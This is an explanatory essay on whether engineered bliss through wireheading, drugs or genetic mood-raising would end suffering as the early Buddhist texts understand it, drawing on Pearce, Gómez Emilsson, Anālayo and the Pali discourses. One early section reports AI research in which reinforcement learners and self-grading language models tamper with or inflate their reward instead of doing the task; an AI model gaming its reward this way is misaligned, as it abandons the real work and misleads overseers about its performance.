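# Wireheading, engineered bliss and the Buddhist distinction between pleasant feeling and liberation

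## What the question is and the terms it needs

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system rather than through events in a person's life. Suppose a wire, drug or other device did this so well that the person using it felt blissful permanently. The question is whether that person's suffering would have ended.

If suffering means feeling bad, then a device that made someone feel wonderful until death would end their suffering almost by definition. In the early Buddhist texts, however, the Buddha traces suffering to craving, the thirst to have things, keep them or be rid of them, and he counts pleasant feeling among the conditions for craving. On this view, a device that supplied endless pleasant feeling would leave the cause of suffering in place and might even strengthen it. The two sides disagree about the device because they disagree about what suffering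 is.

### Two meanings of "wireheading"

The idea of wireheading comes from a 1954 report by James Olds and Peter Milner that rats would repeatedly send current through electrodes in their own brains. Popular accounts, including the Effective Altruism Forum's page *What is wireheading*, often add that some rats kept doing this until they died of hunger or thirst. According to The Next Web (2021), no rats died in the original experiments, though later experiments seemed to show that the stimulation could kill.

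The word came from science fiction, but its exact date is uncertain. *Organlegging*, an entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, records that Larry Niven's story "The Organleggers" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969. In the story, a detective finds a friend starved to death with a current running into the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven usually gets credit for the term, but a reader who browsed through the story for the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* found only "current addiction" there, and found "wirehead" in a Niven story from 1973. Another contributor remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but did not look up the passage.

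Researchers in artificial intelligence then borrowed it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats addictive drugs and wires in reward centres as corruptions of a mammal's system of motives, and asks whether something could similarly corrupt an AI system's utility function, the numerical measure of what the system is meant to pursue. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter apply the worry to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act in ways that increase a numerical reward. They argue that such an agent has an incentive to take a shortcut to the sensor that reports the reward.

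*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short argument showing how strong that incentive can be. It assumes that reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, that tampering always makes the instrument read 1, and that honest work earns at most *r*, which is below 1. Tampering now then yields at least 1 − *r* more than working now, however much the agent values later rewards, because after either choice the best it can do is tamper forever. The paper also reports tests on two small language models that graded their own answers and received the grade as reward. On a news summarization task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward.

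*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that an agent with a limited appetite will satisfy it and then do its task. Its agents had a signal that worked like a bodily need, with a provable cap on the reward for relieving it. In both tasks, they relieved the need and left the task unsolved, although solving it was the better policy at every setting the researchers checked. A modest penalty for resetting the signal restored task performance.

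In wireheading, whether of people or machines, a signal stops tracking what it was supposed to track. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the rats' electrodes and pleasure-giving drugs beside its hypothetical cases of software that rewrites its own reward function. But the dispute over engineered bliss is about a subject who feels, and nothing in the experiments with machines requires the machine to feel anything. The training procedure strengthens whatever made a number go up. In this report, "wireheading" with no qualifier therefore means something done to people. One scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum's page connects the two senses: a powerful AI system with the simple goal of making humans happy pursues that goal by wireheading them.

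### Four test cases

"Bliss" covers conditions too different for a single verdict. Four imaginary devices help to keep them apart.

The owner of a pleasure implant can touch a switch and feel more intense pleasure than food, sex or music has ever given her, for as long as the current runs. In this example, someone feeds her, so she does not starve like the man in Niven's story. The implant changes nothing else about her, and when the current stops she has the same debts, memories and habits of mind as before.

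With a raised baseline, a single treatment permanently lifts a man's ordinary mood, with no switch to press, and leaves him able to function. He still goes to work, pulls his hand off a hot stove and misses a friend who has moved away, but his worst hours feel better than most people's good ones. This is closer than the wire to what serious defenders of engineered happiness want. *Wirehead Hedonism*, one such defense, mentions drugs and genetic changes as counterparts of the wire, and objects that the pleasure-crazed rat has come to symbolize everything wrong with "unnatural" pleasure.

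The absorption inducer is a headset that puts its wearer into *jhāna*, or absorption, at the press of a button. Absorptions are states of deep concentration that Buddhist meditators train to reach, and the Buddha of the early texts praises them. For an hour, the wearer is in exactly the same state as a trained monk, without having done the training. Since this bliss does not come from food, sex or any other object of the senses, nobody can dismiss it as ordinary indulgence.

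The craving remover permanently ends a woman's craving in one procedure, without adding any pleasure. Sugar still tastes pleasant to her and a burn still hurts, and she can still see good reasons to eat lunch or run cold water over her hand. But she no longer craves for the sweetness to continue or for the pain to stop.

The Dalai Lama has said that he would volunteer for something close to this last device. Addressing the Society for Neuroscience in November 2005, he said he could give up his daily hours of meditation if a mild shock to the brain would rid him of negative emotions. Scientific American's *Meditations on the Brain* quotes him as saying "I would be the first patient!", though its reporter took him to be half joking. The Scientist's *Dalai drama averted* describes the operation as surgery to remove hatred and jealousy. A person free of both could still want things badly, so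 the remark does not settle what he would think of the craving remover. It does suggest that he saw nothing absurd in reaching a meditator's goal by surgery.

### What the Buddhist terms mean

The Buddha's basic teaching is the four noble truths: suffering exists, it arises from craving, it ends when craving ends, and a path of ethical conduct, mental training and wisdom leads to that end.

"Suffering" here translates the Pali word *dukkha*, which has a broader meaning. *Dukkha* includes pain and distress, but also the unsatisfactoriness of anything that depends on conditions and so cannot last. A perfect holiday is *dukkha* in this sense, even while it is enjoyable. In one discourse, the Buddha tells his monks that pleasant feelings "should be known as painful" (Nyanaponika's translation, in *Contemplation of Feeling*). Nyanaponika was a German-born monk who worked in Sri Lanka, and his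 1983 introduction is a useful guide to the rest of the vocabulary.

Feeling (*vedanā*) is the tone of an experience as pleasant, painful or neutral. Nyanaponika warns against confusing it with emotion, which adds liking, disliking and thought. The sweetness of a mango comes with a pleasant feeling, while delight in the mango and the plan to buy more are further mental events. In his account, every conscious experience has some feeling tone, so avoiding excitement does not end feeling. In the *Bahuvedaniya Sutta* (translated by Thanissaro Bhikkhu, Access to Insight), a carpenter insists to a monk that there are only two kinds of feeling, because he regards neutral feeling as a refined pleasure. The Buddha accepts both the twofold and threefold counts.

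Craving (*taṇhā*, literally "thirst") is the cause of suffering according to the second noble truth. It includes the wish to get something pleasant, to hold on to it, and to be rid of what hurts. Feeling is a condition for craving, but Nyanaponika stresses that it need not lead to craving. The whole Buddhist training depends on the possibility of feeling without craving.

*Nibbāna*, better known in English by its Sanskrit form, "nirvana", is the extinguishing of greed, hatred and delusion, and with them of suffering. An *arahant* is a person who has reached it fully and permanently. Arahants still have ordinary bodies and pleasant and painful feelings until they die. A person in dreamless sleep craves nothing, and a woman with the pleasure implant may well crave nothing while the current runs. Neither is an arahant by the standard in the texts, because craving can still arise in them later.

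Insight (*vipassanā*), the means to liberation, is the direct understanding that experience is impermanent, unsatisfactory and not a self. Merely agreeing with that description is not enough. Nyanaponika describes a meditator who repeatedly watches feelings arise and vanish, without any thought of owning them, until the habitual link between feeling and craving weakens and breaks. Perhaps the hardest question raised by the craving remover is whether insight is just one way of removing craving, which good enough surgery could replace, or whether removing craving partly consists in understanding something.

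### Which texts, and which Buddhists

Most of these definitions rest on the Pali discourses, a large collection of sermons and conversations attributed to the Buddha and his leading disciples. They belong to the scriptures of Theravāda, the main Buddhist tradition of Sri Lanka, Thailand and Myanmar. Historians usually date the Buddha's death to the fifth century BCE or close to 400 BCE. Monks passed the discourses on by recitation and, according to Sri Lankan tradition, first wrote them down in the first century BCE. Other early schools preserved parallel versions, many of which survive in Chinese translation. From the overlap, many specialists infer that a common core goes back to the first few centuries after the Buddha. Sceptics reply that the surviving Pali manuscripts are much later and that nobody can date the contents securely. "The early texts" therefore means the oldest layer of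 teaching that scholars can reconstruct with some confidence, which may differ from what the Buddha said.

It also does not describe all Buddhists. The Mahāyāna traditions of East Asia and Tibet regard personal release from suffering as too small an aim. Their ideal is the bodhisattva, who seeks awakening for the sake of all beings. Some tantric schools depart further from the Pali account and use bliss itself as a means to awakening. The Dalai Lama's tradition includes such practices, so his remark to the neuroscientists is not a guide to Theravāda doctrine.

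### The ladder of meditative states

The absorption inducer needs a more exact specification because the early texts distinguish several states that an engineer might confuse. After the carpenter's dispute in the *Bahuvedaniya Sutta*, the Buddha describes nine successive states above the pleasures of the senses: four absorptions, four "formless" attainments in which awareness of physical form has dropped away, and finally the cessation attainment, in which perception and feeling stop. In the table, "rapture" means an energetic joy, distinct from the calmer pleasure that outlasts it.

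| State | What the meditator's mind is like | Feeling present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First absorption | Withdrawn from sense pleasures; directed thought continues | Pleasant, with rapture |
| Second absorption | Directed thought falls still; awareness is unified | Pleasant, with rapture |
| Third absorption | Rapture fades; the mind is even and alert | Pleasant, without rapture |
| Fourth absorption | Equanimity and mindfulness are pure | Neutral |
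| Infinite space | Perception of physical form is gone | Neutral |
| Infinite consciousness | Consciousness seems boundless | Neutral |
| Nothingness | The meditator perceives that there is nothing | Neutral |
| Neither perception nor non-perception | Perception is too faint to count as present or absent | Neutral |
| Cessation attainment | Perception and feeling have stopped | None |

The discourse specifies the feeling for the four absorptions but not for the formless attainments; the label "neutral" for those comes from the later Theravāda classification. The Buddha calls every step a more refined pleasure than the one below it, including the five that contain neutral feeling and the last, which contains no feeling. "Pleasure" in these translations therefore covers more than pleasant feeling. The bliss of the pleasure implant and the raised baseline is pleasant feeling, and so is that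 of the absorption inducer if its makers stop at the third absorption.

All nine states are temporary, including the cessation attainment, which is easy to mistake for nibbāna because both are free of suffering.

### Four answers

The first answer is that bliss is enough. On this view, suffering consists of bad feeling, so a device that permanently replaced bad feeling with good would end it. The Buddhist reply is that bliss is not liberation, because a person who feels wonderful can still be prone to craving. Many Western philosophers hold that bliss is not the same as a good life, and they usually argue from Robert Nozick's experience machine of 1974, an imaginary device that would give its user any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. A fourth position is that the Buddhists are right about the goal, but liberation itself could be engineered.

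Some of these answers are compatible. A person can agree with the Buddhists about the pleasure implant and still choose the craving remover. Nozick's followers might refuse both, since they care more about contact with the real world than about ending their suffering. Defenders of bliss can also claim much less than the first answer does. The forum post *On Wireheading* recommends electrical stimulation of the brain's reward circuits for extreme human suffering, and someone could accept that as medicine while denying that it ends suffering in the Buddhist sense.

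## The case that engineered bliss would end suffering

The claim that bliss is enough starts from hedonism about well-being, a theory of what makes a life go well for the person living it. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp defines hedonism as the view that only pleasure is good for any being, and that pleasure is good simply because it is pleasant. Few philosophers now accept it. Silverstein (2000) tries to defend it in *In Defense of Happiness*, but admits that most philosophers consider it "just long enough to dismiss it".

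Hedonists also hold that only bad feeling is bad for anyone, and they need a broad notion of bad feeling. Gregory (2015), in *Hedonism*, points out that eating a sand sandwich is unpleasant and bad for you, though not painful. Dietz (2021) uses the word "displeasure", which covers such cases. Hedonists need not prefer parties to work, and can approve of someone who works long, miserable hours in order to retire early and live in peaceful contemplation.

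### From good feeling to the end of suffering

Much of hedonism's appeal comes from the thought that nothing can make your life better or worse without affecting your experience. Gregory imagines having a brother in Australia he has no contact with. In one day the brother enjoys a party, breaks an arm, learns that he will soon die of cancer and then hears that doctors can cure it. It would be strange if Gregory's own well-being had gone up and down all day without his noticing.

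Strictly applied, this thought means that two people with exactly the same experiences are equally well off, whatever produced those experiences. The argument for engineered bliss then runs as follows:

1. To suffer is to feel bad.
2. The cause of a feeling makes no difference to how bad it is, unless the person can feel that difference too.
3. A device could ensure that a person never felt bad again.
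4. So the device would end that person's suffering.

Someone could accept all four steps without being a hedonist, since a person who values friendship and knowledge for their own sake can still think that suffering is just bad feeling. Hedonists also claim that the owner of the device would lose nothing else that mattered to her well-being, and Nozick's experience machine is an objection to that claim. The conclusion does not require bliss, since permanent numbness would also end bad feeling. Hedonists prefer bliss because they count pleasure as good in itself.

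Gregory warns that the thought about experience is so close to hedonism that it may persuade only people already inclined to agree. The first step has a similar weakness in a debate with Buddhists, because anyone who uses "suffering" in the wider sense of *dukkha* will reject it. But most other people would probably grant it without argument.

### Pearce's plan

The best-known programme for putting this into practice is David Pearce's. Pearce is a British philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes using technology to overcome human biological limits. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) proposes to eliminate suffering in every sentient creature through genetic engineering and nanotechnology, over perhaps the next thousand years. He argues that sadness, anxiety and discontent survive because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. Evolution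 also left us with feedback mechanisms that lower our mood after good fortune, so lottery winners and newlyweds are soon discontented again. In his view, no political reform or personal success can overcome this.

Pearce answers the objection that pain is useful by arguing that the difference between better and worse feelings guides a creature, and that both could be pleasant. In a conversation with Raal (2025) in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he put today's range of feeling at −10 to +10 and imagined a genetically engineered range of +70 to +100. He calls the differences within such a range "gradients of bliss".

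He gives only the end points, but the simplest rule connecting the two scales is

new feeling = 85 + 1.5 × old feeling.

This rescaling turns a feeling of −10 into 70, 0 into 85 and +10 into 100. Whatever felt worse before still feels worse, so a creature that always chose the option with the best expected feeling would make the same choices as it does now, even under uncertainty, but would never feel bad.

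Real people may not work like that. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves seriously because nothing warns them in time. Pearce would keep a warning signal, but no formula can show whether a drop in well-being from 95 to 75 would make someone pull their hand off a hot stove. He concedes that lifelong, discerning bliss is harder to prove feasible than raw pleasure.

Pearce sorts the possible methods into "genes, drugs or electrodes" and prefers genes, with drugs as a stopgap. The drugs he has in mind would work slowly, because he blames addiction largely on how quickly a drug rewards the user. Nicotine gives its mild reward about seven seconds after a puff. He suggests that crack cocaine would be far less of a problem if its rush came ten days late.

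### The hedonic set point

All this depends on the hedonic set point, the level of mood around which a person's feelings fluctuate and to which they tend to return. Oravecz, Tuerlinckx and Vandekerckhove built a mathematical model of such fluctuations, which Gómez Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, uses in his own defense of engineered happiness. It treats mood as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is a random walk with a constant pull towards home. In one dimension, over a short stretch of time,

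change in mood = *k* × (home − mood) × time + random disturbance,

where *k* is the strength of the pull. Suppose a woman's home value is 5 and a promotion lifts her to 9. Leaving aside the random part, the gap of 4 shrinks to 2, then after the same interval again to 1, and so on. The promotion fades, and only a change in the home value would last. The full model tracks arousal as well as pleasantness. From a series of self-reports, it estimates each person's home value, typical speed of change and size of swings.

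This is better evidence that people differ than that their set points are permanent. The model assumes that each person has a home value and allows it to vary with the time of day. A good fit would not show that genes determine the home value or that it stays the same for decades.

Pearce finds more direct encouragement in hyperthymic people, who are unusually cheerful most of the time without being manic. They show that a high baseline mood is compatible with an ordinary working life, but not that a treatment could give a gloomy adult the same temperament or that anyone feels better than neutral all the time.

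Pearce cites iproniazid as a precedent for treatment. Doctors at an American sanatorium gave the drug to tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s, and after a few weeks many became exceptionally happy. He says the effect did not wear off with use and denies that relief at getting better explains it, though these patients were recovering from a serious disease. He also acknowledges that older drugs of the same class can be dangerous without a strict diet. The case makes a lasting lift in mood seem possible, but such a lift is far less than a life without bad feeling.

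### Why not simply use the wire?

If only pleasure counts, the pleasure implant looks like a simpler solution. According to *Wirehead Hedonism*, people tire of food and sex but never of direct stimulation of the brain's reward pathways. Pearce considers a life of raw bliss a legitimate choice but does not recommend it.

Constant maximum pleasure would remove the gradients that are supposed to guide behaviour. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, adds that a person facing a future of intense, uniform bliss intuitively feels that it "wouldn't be me", whereas raising her hedonic set point would preserve most of her values, memories and preferences and let her go on living in the real world. These are odd reasons for a strict hedonist to give, because someone who thinks only feeling matters shouldn't object to losing herself in perfect bliss. They work better as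 an appeal to people who aren't strict hedonists. When Raal suggested that the genetic route might win support because it works with people's existing biases, Pearce said he hoped so.

Pearce told Raal that the brain's "pleasure centers" are probably better described as "desire centers". If so, a rat's frantic lever-pressing shows how much it wants the current, but may be poor evidence of how good the current feels.

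Gómez Emilsson, who writes the blog Qualia Computing, is more willing to keep the word "wireheading", but he thinks most versions of it would go badly. He distinguishes fast, slow and spiritual euphoria. Fast euphoria comes with stimulants, exercise or the expectation of something great, and slow euphoria comes with opioids, massage or hugging someone you love. Spiritual euphoria concerns how a person sees "the big picture", and people seek it through philosophy, religious practice or psychedelics.

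The first difficulty is tolerance. Repeated use of a drug weakens its effect and strengthens the opposite state, so too much of a calming drug brings lasting anxiety and too much of a stimulant brings lasting low mood. He says electrodes apparently avoid both effects. He is tentative about this, but the claim matters to his case because bliss cannot be permanent without some way around tolerance.

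Even without tolerance, a person could get stuck in one kind of euphoria. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever she is doing, which is why someone on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. It also narrows her sense of who she is. A woman who saves for retirement when sober, because she identifies with the person she will be in 2059, identifies on the drug with herself for the next few hours. Gómez Emilsson expects that a generation could be "lost" to a single kind of euphoria in this way.

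His solution is to redesign the brain so that experiencing one kind of euphoria temporarily dulls it and makes another kind easier to reach. His imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, are hyper-motivated in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night, which prepares them for the next morning's zest. They always feel wonderful but aren't compelled to stay in any one state. He also wants them to remain productive, because he fears that minds indifferent to happiness would otherwise outcompete them.

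Nobody knows how to build such a brain, and he expects the research to cost billions of dollars. The design is still an advance on the implant because it is meant to eliminate compulsion. He says the cycle would deliver euphoria "with no craving as a result". That is true if craving means being unable to leave a pleasure. But Leona leaves her morning pleasure because the afternoon has become more attractive, and a Buddhist could call that craving too.

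### What Pearce says to Buddhists

Pearce, writing for Sentient Developments, calls his project a blueprint for carrying out the Buddha's aspiration for all living things. His ethics make this link to Buddhism more plausible, because he is a negative utilitarian, meaning that he puts reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness. He told Raal that no amount of joy could justify the torment of a single child.

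Pearce (2015), in *Buddhism vs. Utilitarianism*, argues that Buddhist methods are too weak: meditation may bring some relief, but the Eightfold Path cannot reset anyone's "emotional thermostat". Gómez Emilsson's own research complicates this a little. He analysed mood reports from hundreds of thousands of users of a social network and found that those who gave religious or spiritual reasons for their feelings tended to stay in positive moods for longer. Self-reports from one website cannot show that spiritual practice was the cause, and Gómez Emilsson doubts that it would work for everyone. But Pearce offers no test of long-term meditators to support his claim about the Eightfold Path.

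He accepts that desire and attachment often lead to heartbreak, but claims that people with the strongest and most varied appetites tend to be the least unhappy. In many people, he says, the loss of desire looks more like depression than enlightenment, though he grants that Buddhists have something else in mind. He would therefore leave desire alone and remove the capacity for heartbreak. After that, he writes, "it will be safe to follow one's heart's desire without limit".

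Pearce thinks that craving causes suffering only in creatures whose biology lets them feel bad, just as peanuts cause a reaction only in people who are allergic to them. Someone who could cure their allergy would have no reason to give up peanuts, and by the same reasoning, creatures that could no longer feel bad would have no reason to give up craving. However, Pearce uses *dukkha* to mean periods of distress, which are only part of what the Pali word covers. His promise to consign *dukkha* to "historical oblivion" therefore applies only to that part.

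If the treatment worked perfectly, the man with the raised baseline would have no hangover, because there would be no high to come down from, and he would never need a larger dose. When he missed his friend, his afternoon would be slightly less blissful than it might have been. A Buddhist could say that he still craves, and Pearce could agree, since the man would want his friend back and want the afternoon to go on, but it would not hurt him to get neither. A Buddhist could also say, correctly, that his happiness depends on conditions and will end when he dies, but this would never trouble him.

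Pearce sometimes asks whether, if we met an alien civilization that had abolished suffering and lived on gradients of bliss, we would urge it to bring suffering back. Hardly anyone would, and few Buddhists would ask a doctor to reverse this man's treatment. A Buddhist who still says that he suffers has to explain where in his life the suffering is.

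## Why pleasant feeling leads to craving in Buddhist psychology

In the early texts, the trouble starts when craving follows a feeling and leads by further steps to suffering. A treatment that makes every feeling pleasant doesn't by itself change any of the steps that come after feeling.

### From contact to clinging

The standard sequence has twelve links, and four matter here: contact, feeling, craving and clinging. Contact is the meeting of a sense organ, an object and consciousness. The Buddha counts the mind as a sixth sense, so remembering a mango involves contact, just as tasting one does. Each contact brings a pleasant, painful or neutral feeling.

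When a girl bites into a mango, her tongue, the fruit and her awareness of the taste come together, and a pleasant feeling arises. She wasn't thinking about mangoes before, but now she wants the feeling to continue, which is craving. Clinging is a stronger attachment to the same thing. She comes to think of the last mango as hers and is furious when her brother takes it.

In *Saṁyutta Nikāya 36*, a collection of discourses on feeling, the Buddha compares contact to rubbing two fire-sticks and feeling to the heat, which dies away when the sticks part. The pleasure implant fits this comparison fairly well. Nyanaponika treats contact as a mental event, so the implant's current would be only its physical cause, but the pleasure would still end when the contact did.

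*From Craving to Liberation* (Anālayo, 2009) draws on the Pali discourses to explain how pleasant feeling leads to craving. In this account, a person comes to crave something agreeable when she mistakes it for something lasting and truly satisfying, and then makes it her own. In one discourse, a thirsty man gulps down a delicious drink although he knows it is poisoned.

People can crave more even when they already have plenty. In another discourse that Anālayo retells, King Koravya can't understand why Raṭṭhapāla, a healthy young man from the richest house in town, has become a monk. Raṭṭhapāla asks what the king would do if he heard of a wealthy country to the east that was easy to conquer. The king says he would conquer it, and he gives the same answer for the other directions and for lands far across the sea. He is already the most powerful man in his kingdom, and getting what he wanted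 has not made him want less.

### What feeling needs before it can produce craving

Pain can lead to craving as well. A short verse in Buddhaghosa's *Visuddhimagga*, a fifth-century manual that Ñāṇamoli translated as *The Path of Purification* (1964), describes how a man in pain longs for pleasure, a man who finds pleasure longs for more, and the peace of neutral feeling counts as a pleasure too. On this account, any of the three kinds of feeling can lead to craving, but craving cannot arise without feeling.

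Pleasant feeling isn't enough to produce craving, since an arahant, a fully liberated person, still has pleasant feelings but doesn't crave. If feeling were enough, nobody could be free of craving while awake and alive. In a discourse known for its image of a man struck by two darts, the Buddha says that ordinary people and instructed disciples both have pleasant, painful and neutral feelings, but the ordinary person feels them "attached" and the disciple feels them "detached". According to the commentary that Bhikkhu Bodhi cites in his notes, the disciple here is above all the arahant.

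Buddhaghosa adds in the same verse that feeling leads to craving only where there is an "inherent tendency", so the perfect saint, who has no such tendency, is free of craving. Even feeling and tendency together don't always produce craving. Nyanaponika points out that many of the faint impressions of an ordinary day end in a brief feeling without any further reaction, and he thinks mindfulness can stop the reaction to stronger ones.

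Pearce's peanut comparison fits the Buddhist account of craving well. Pleasure corresponds to the peanut, the tendency to crave to the allergy, and craving itself to the allergic reaction. Both Pearce and the Buddha want to cure an allergy so that people can eat safely, but Pearce would do this by removing the capacity to feel bad, and the Buddha by removing the tendency to crave.

### The tendencies that stay behind

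The Pali word for such a tendency is *anusaya*, which suggests something lying dormant. Anālayo (2018), in *The Underlying Tendencies*, illustrates it with a baby boy lying on his back. He has no notion of sensual pleasure and cannot yet lust after anything, but the Buddha says the baby already has the tendency to sensual lust.

Three of these tendencies correspond to the three kinds of feeling. Lust goes with pleasant feeling, aversion with painful feeling and ignorance with neutral feeling. The Buddha gives this pairing in *Saṁyutta Nikāya 36*, as does the nun Dhammadinnā in *The Shorter Set of Questions & Answers*, whose translator renders *anusaya* as "obsession". "Lust" here covers passion for anything pleasant, including a quiet afternoon. A person with the tendency to lust welcomes a pleasant feeling, delights in it and holds on to it. A person with the tendency to aversion grieves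 over a painful feeling and beats his breast.

Ignorance is harder to spot because neutral feelings are easy to overlook. The person doesn't notice how these feelings come and go, or what is attractive or unsatisfactory about them. Elsewhere, Anālayo gives the example of watching the breath. This usually feels neutral, so the mind gets bored and looks for something more entertaining.

If an engineer removed a woman's pain and raised her pleasure, little would provoke her tendency to aversion, so she would become easier to live with. The tendency would remain, though, and if the pain came back she would presumably hate it as much as before. The added pleasure would also stimulate her tendency to lust more than ever. A verse in the *Dhammapada*, a popular collection of the Buddha's sayings, compares craving to a felled tree that grows back because its roots are still in the ground.

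Pearce could fairly ask why a tendency that never shows itself should matter. Anālayo reports that later Buddhist schools struggled to explain how something unwholesome could be present in a mind that was entirely wholesome at that moment. The easiest answer is to treat the tendency as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. But such a glass works as well as an unbreakable one, and the woman's dormant aversion will likewise do her no harm if the engineer can guarantee that pain will not return. The Buddhist argument is stronger in the case of lust, because lust is triggered by pleasant feeling, which the engineer has supplied.

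In the discourse on the two darts, the Buddha also explains why people reach for pleasure. An ordinary person in pain seeks sensual pleasure because he "does not know of any escape" from pain other than that. The other escape is insight. When a pleasant feeling arises, the monk is to consider that it depends on the body and cannot be permanent, because the body is impermanent. According to the Buddha, a monk who keeps contemplating feelings in this way abandons the tendency to lust. The man with the raised baseline could try the same exercise, since his good mood still depends on an impermanent body, even though his treatment changed that body.

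### Pleasure without lust

None of this makes pleasure bad in itself. In a verse translated on Access to Insight, the Buddha says that sensuality lies in a person's lustful intention, while the beautiful things in the world remain as they are. Dhammadinnā goes further when the layman Visākha asks her whether the tendency to lust must be abandoned with regard to all pleasant feeling. She says no, and gives the first absorption as the exception. A monk who enters it abandons passion, and the tendency to lust does not attach to the pleasure he feels there.

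She makes matching exceptions for painful and neutral feeling. One is the sorrow of a monk who longs for a liberation he hasn't reached, which doesn't feed aversion. The other is the neutral feeling of the fourth absorption. Visākha reports the conversation to the Buddha, who says he would have given the same answers.

Anālayo (2018), in *The Potential of Pleasant Feelings*, connects the exception about pleasure with a turning point in the Buddha's life. Before his awakening, the future Buddha had tried to subdue his mind by force, held his breath, and starved himself until he was dangerously weak. Then he remembered entering the first absorption as a boy, and asked himself why he was afraid of a happiness that had nothing to do with sensuality or unwholesome states. Anālayo concludes that there is no need to reject pleasure in principle. He describes a path of increasingly refined happiness,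 which comes first from a clear conscience, then from restraining the senses, and then from absorption. He recommends asking of any pleasure whether it leads towards dispassion and freedom or further into bondage.

In a translator's note, *The Shorter Set of Questions & Answers* gives a narrower reading of the exception, in which the tendency to lust stops attaching to pleasant feeling only after the monk has used the pleasure of absorption as a basis for the understanding that makes him an arahant. Dhammadinnā doesn't mention that further step, which supports Anālayo's reading. But she is answering a question about abandoning the tendency, and a monk who comes out of absorption without being liberated still has it.

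The two readings may differ less than they seem to. Anālayo's claim covers only sensual lust, and only while the experience lasts. His list of the seven standard tendencies separately includes "passion for becoming", the desire to go on existing in some form. A meditator could therefore lose all interest in food and sex during the experience and still be liable to want it to last forever.

Dhammadinnā's exception rests on the monk's having left lust behind, so the pleasure implant doesn't qualify merely because its pleasure bypasses the five senses. Anālayo's question is a better guide. If the owner reaches for the switch whenever the current stops, her pleasure is leading her further into bondage, wherever it comes from. Whether intense pleasure must have that effect is partly an empirical question.

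### The leper and the blind man

In *To Māgaṇḍiya*, the Buddha debates a defender of pleasure, the wandering ascetic Māgaṇḍiya, who calls him a "destroyer of growth" for teaching people to restrain their senses. The Buddha replies that he has lived a life of pleasure himself. As a young man he had three palaces, one for each season, and he spent the four months of the rains entertained by female musicians, without once coming downstairs. He says he doesn't envy people who still live like that, because he has found a delight that surpasses even the bliss of heaven.

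He then asks Māgaṇḍiya to imagine a leper who scratches the scabs off his sores and sears his flesh over a pit of glowing embers. A doctor cures the man. Afterwards he feels no envy when he sees another leper at the embers, and if two strong men dragged him towards the pit, he would struggle to get away. The Buddha asks whether the fire is painful only now or was also painful before. Māgaṇḍiya answers that it was always painful, but the leper's impaired faculties gave him a "skewed perception" of it as pleasant. The Buddha says that people who crave sensual pleasures are in the same condition. The more the leper burns himself, the fouler his sores become, but he gets a little enjoyment from it because they itch.

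When the Buddha praises nibbāna as the greatest ease, Māgaṇḍiya rubs his own limbs and says that this is that ease, since he is healthy and happy and nothing is troubling him. His reply expresses the view that bliss is enough. The Buddha answers with a story about a man blind from birth who has heard how lovely white cloth is and goes looking for some. A trickster gives him a grimy, oil-stained rag, and he puts it on and is delighted. If a doctor later restored his sight, he would lose all his pleasure in the rag and be furious with the man who had fooled him.

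The example of the leper is supposed to show that a person can enjoy something because something is wrong with him. The fire stays the same, so the cure must explain why he loved it before and dreads it now. He is healthier after the cure, so we should trust his later reaction over his earlier one. By the same reasoning, our enjoyment of sensual pleasures would be little evidence that they are good for us, because a person who had lost the craving for them might see them as the cured man sees the fire.

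Dhammadinnā defines pleasant feeling as whatever someone experiences, in body or mind, as pleasant and gratifying. So even in Buddhist terms, a feeling experienced as pleasant cannot itself be painful. When Māgaṇḍiya calls a fire painful to the touch, he is describing the fire rather than the feeling, and a fire can be painful in the sense that it would hurt anyone in good health.

That reading makes sense of the story, but a change in how someone reacts doesn't show which reaction came from the impaired faculty. A woman who becomes severely depressed may stop enjoying music she has loved for years, and we wouldn't conclude that the music was always bad. Pearce could reverse the comparison and argue that people with ordinary moods may be the ones who are ill, while the man with the raised baseline is the cured leper, who can no longer imagine wanting their small consolations.

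To rule this out, the Buddha needs some sign of illness other than a dislike of the embers. In the leper's case, the sign is that his sores get worse. Anālayo accordingly reads the story as being about an act that brings momentary relief but aggravates the condition. On this reading the enjoyment is real, but it comes from scratching an itch, which makes the itch worse, and a healthy man has no need to scratch. The Buddha claims that sensual pleasure works in the same way and that people who indulge in it crave more and more. Neither he nor Māgaṇḍiya has heard of a king who enjoyed every luxury and was at peace while still craving.

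The comparison with the leper is a stronger objection to the pleasure implant than to the raised baseline. If pressing the implant's switch makes its owner want to press it again, she is very like the leper. The man with the raised baseline doesn't do anything to get his pleasure. If his desires aren't growing and he is never in distress, it is hard to say what corresponds to the leper's worsening sores.

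The story of the blind man is a bigger problem for Pearce because it doesn't depend on hidden pain or harmful effects. The man is truly delighted, but he is mistaken about what he is wearing. In the same way, someone can be right that he feels wonderful and wrong that this is the end of suffering. The Buddha tells Māgaṇḍiya that the body he is rubbing is itself a disease, because the Buddha regards any body as an affliction, however healthy it feels at the moment. Pearce might reply that he promised only pleasant feeling, not the end of suffering as the Buddha understood it. That would be a reasonable defense if he did not also claim to be carrying out the Buddha's aspiration.

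The Buddha admits that he cannot settle the matter by argument. If he taught Māgaṇḍiya about nibbāna and Māgaṇḍiya failed to see it, the lesson would only be wearisome, like a doctor's work on eyes that never clear. This leaves an outsider with no independent way to check the reports of people who say their sight has returned. Māgaṇḍiya is willing to find out for himself and asks to become a monk.

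### "Whatever is felt is included in suffering"

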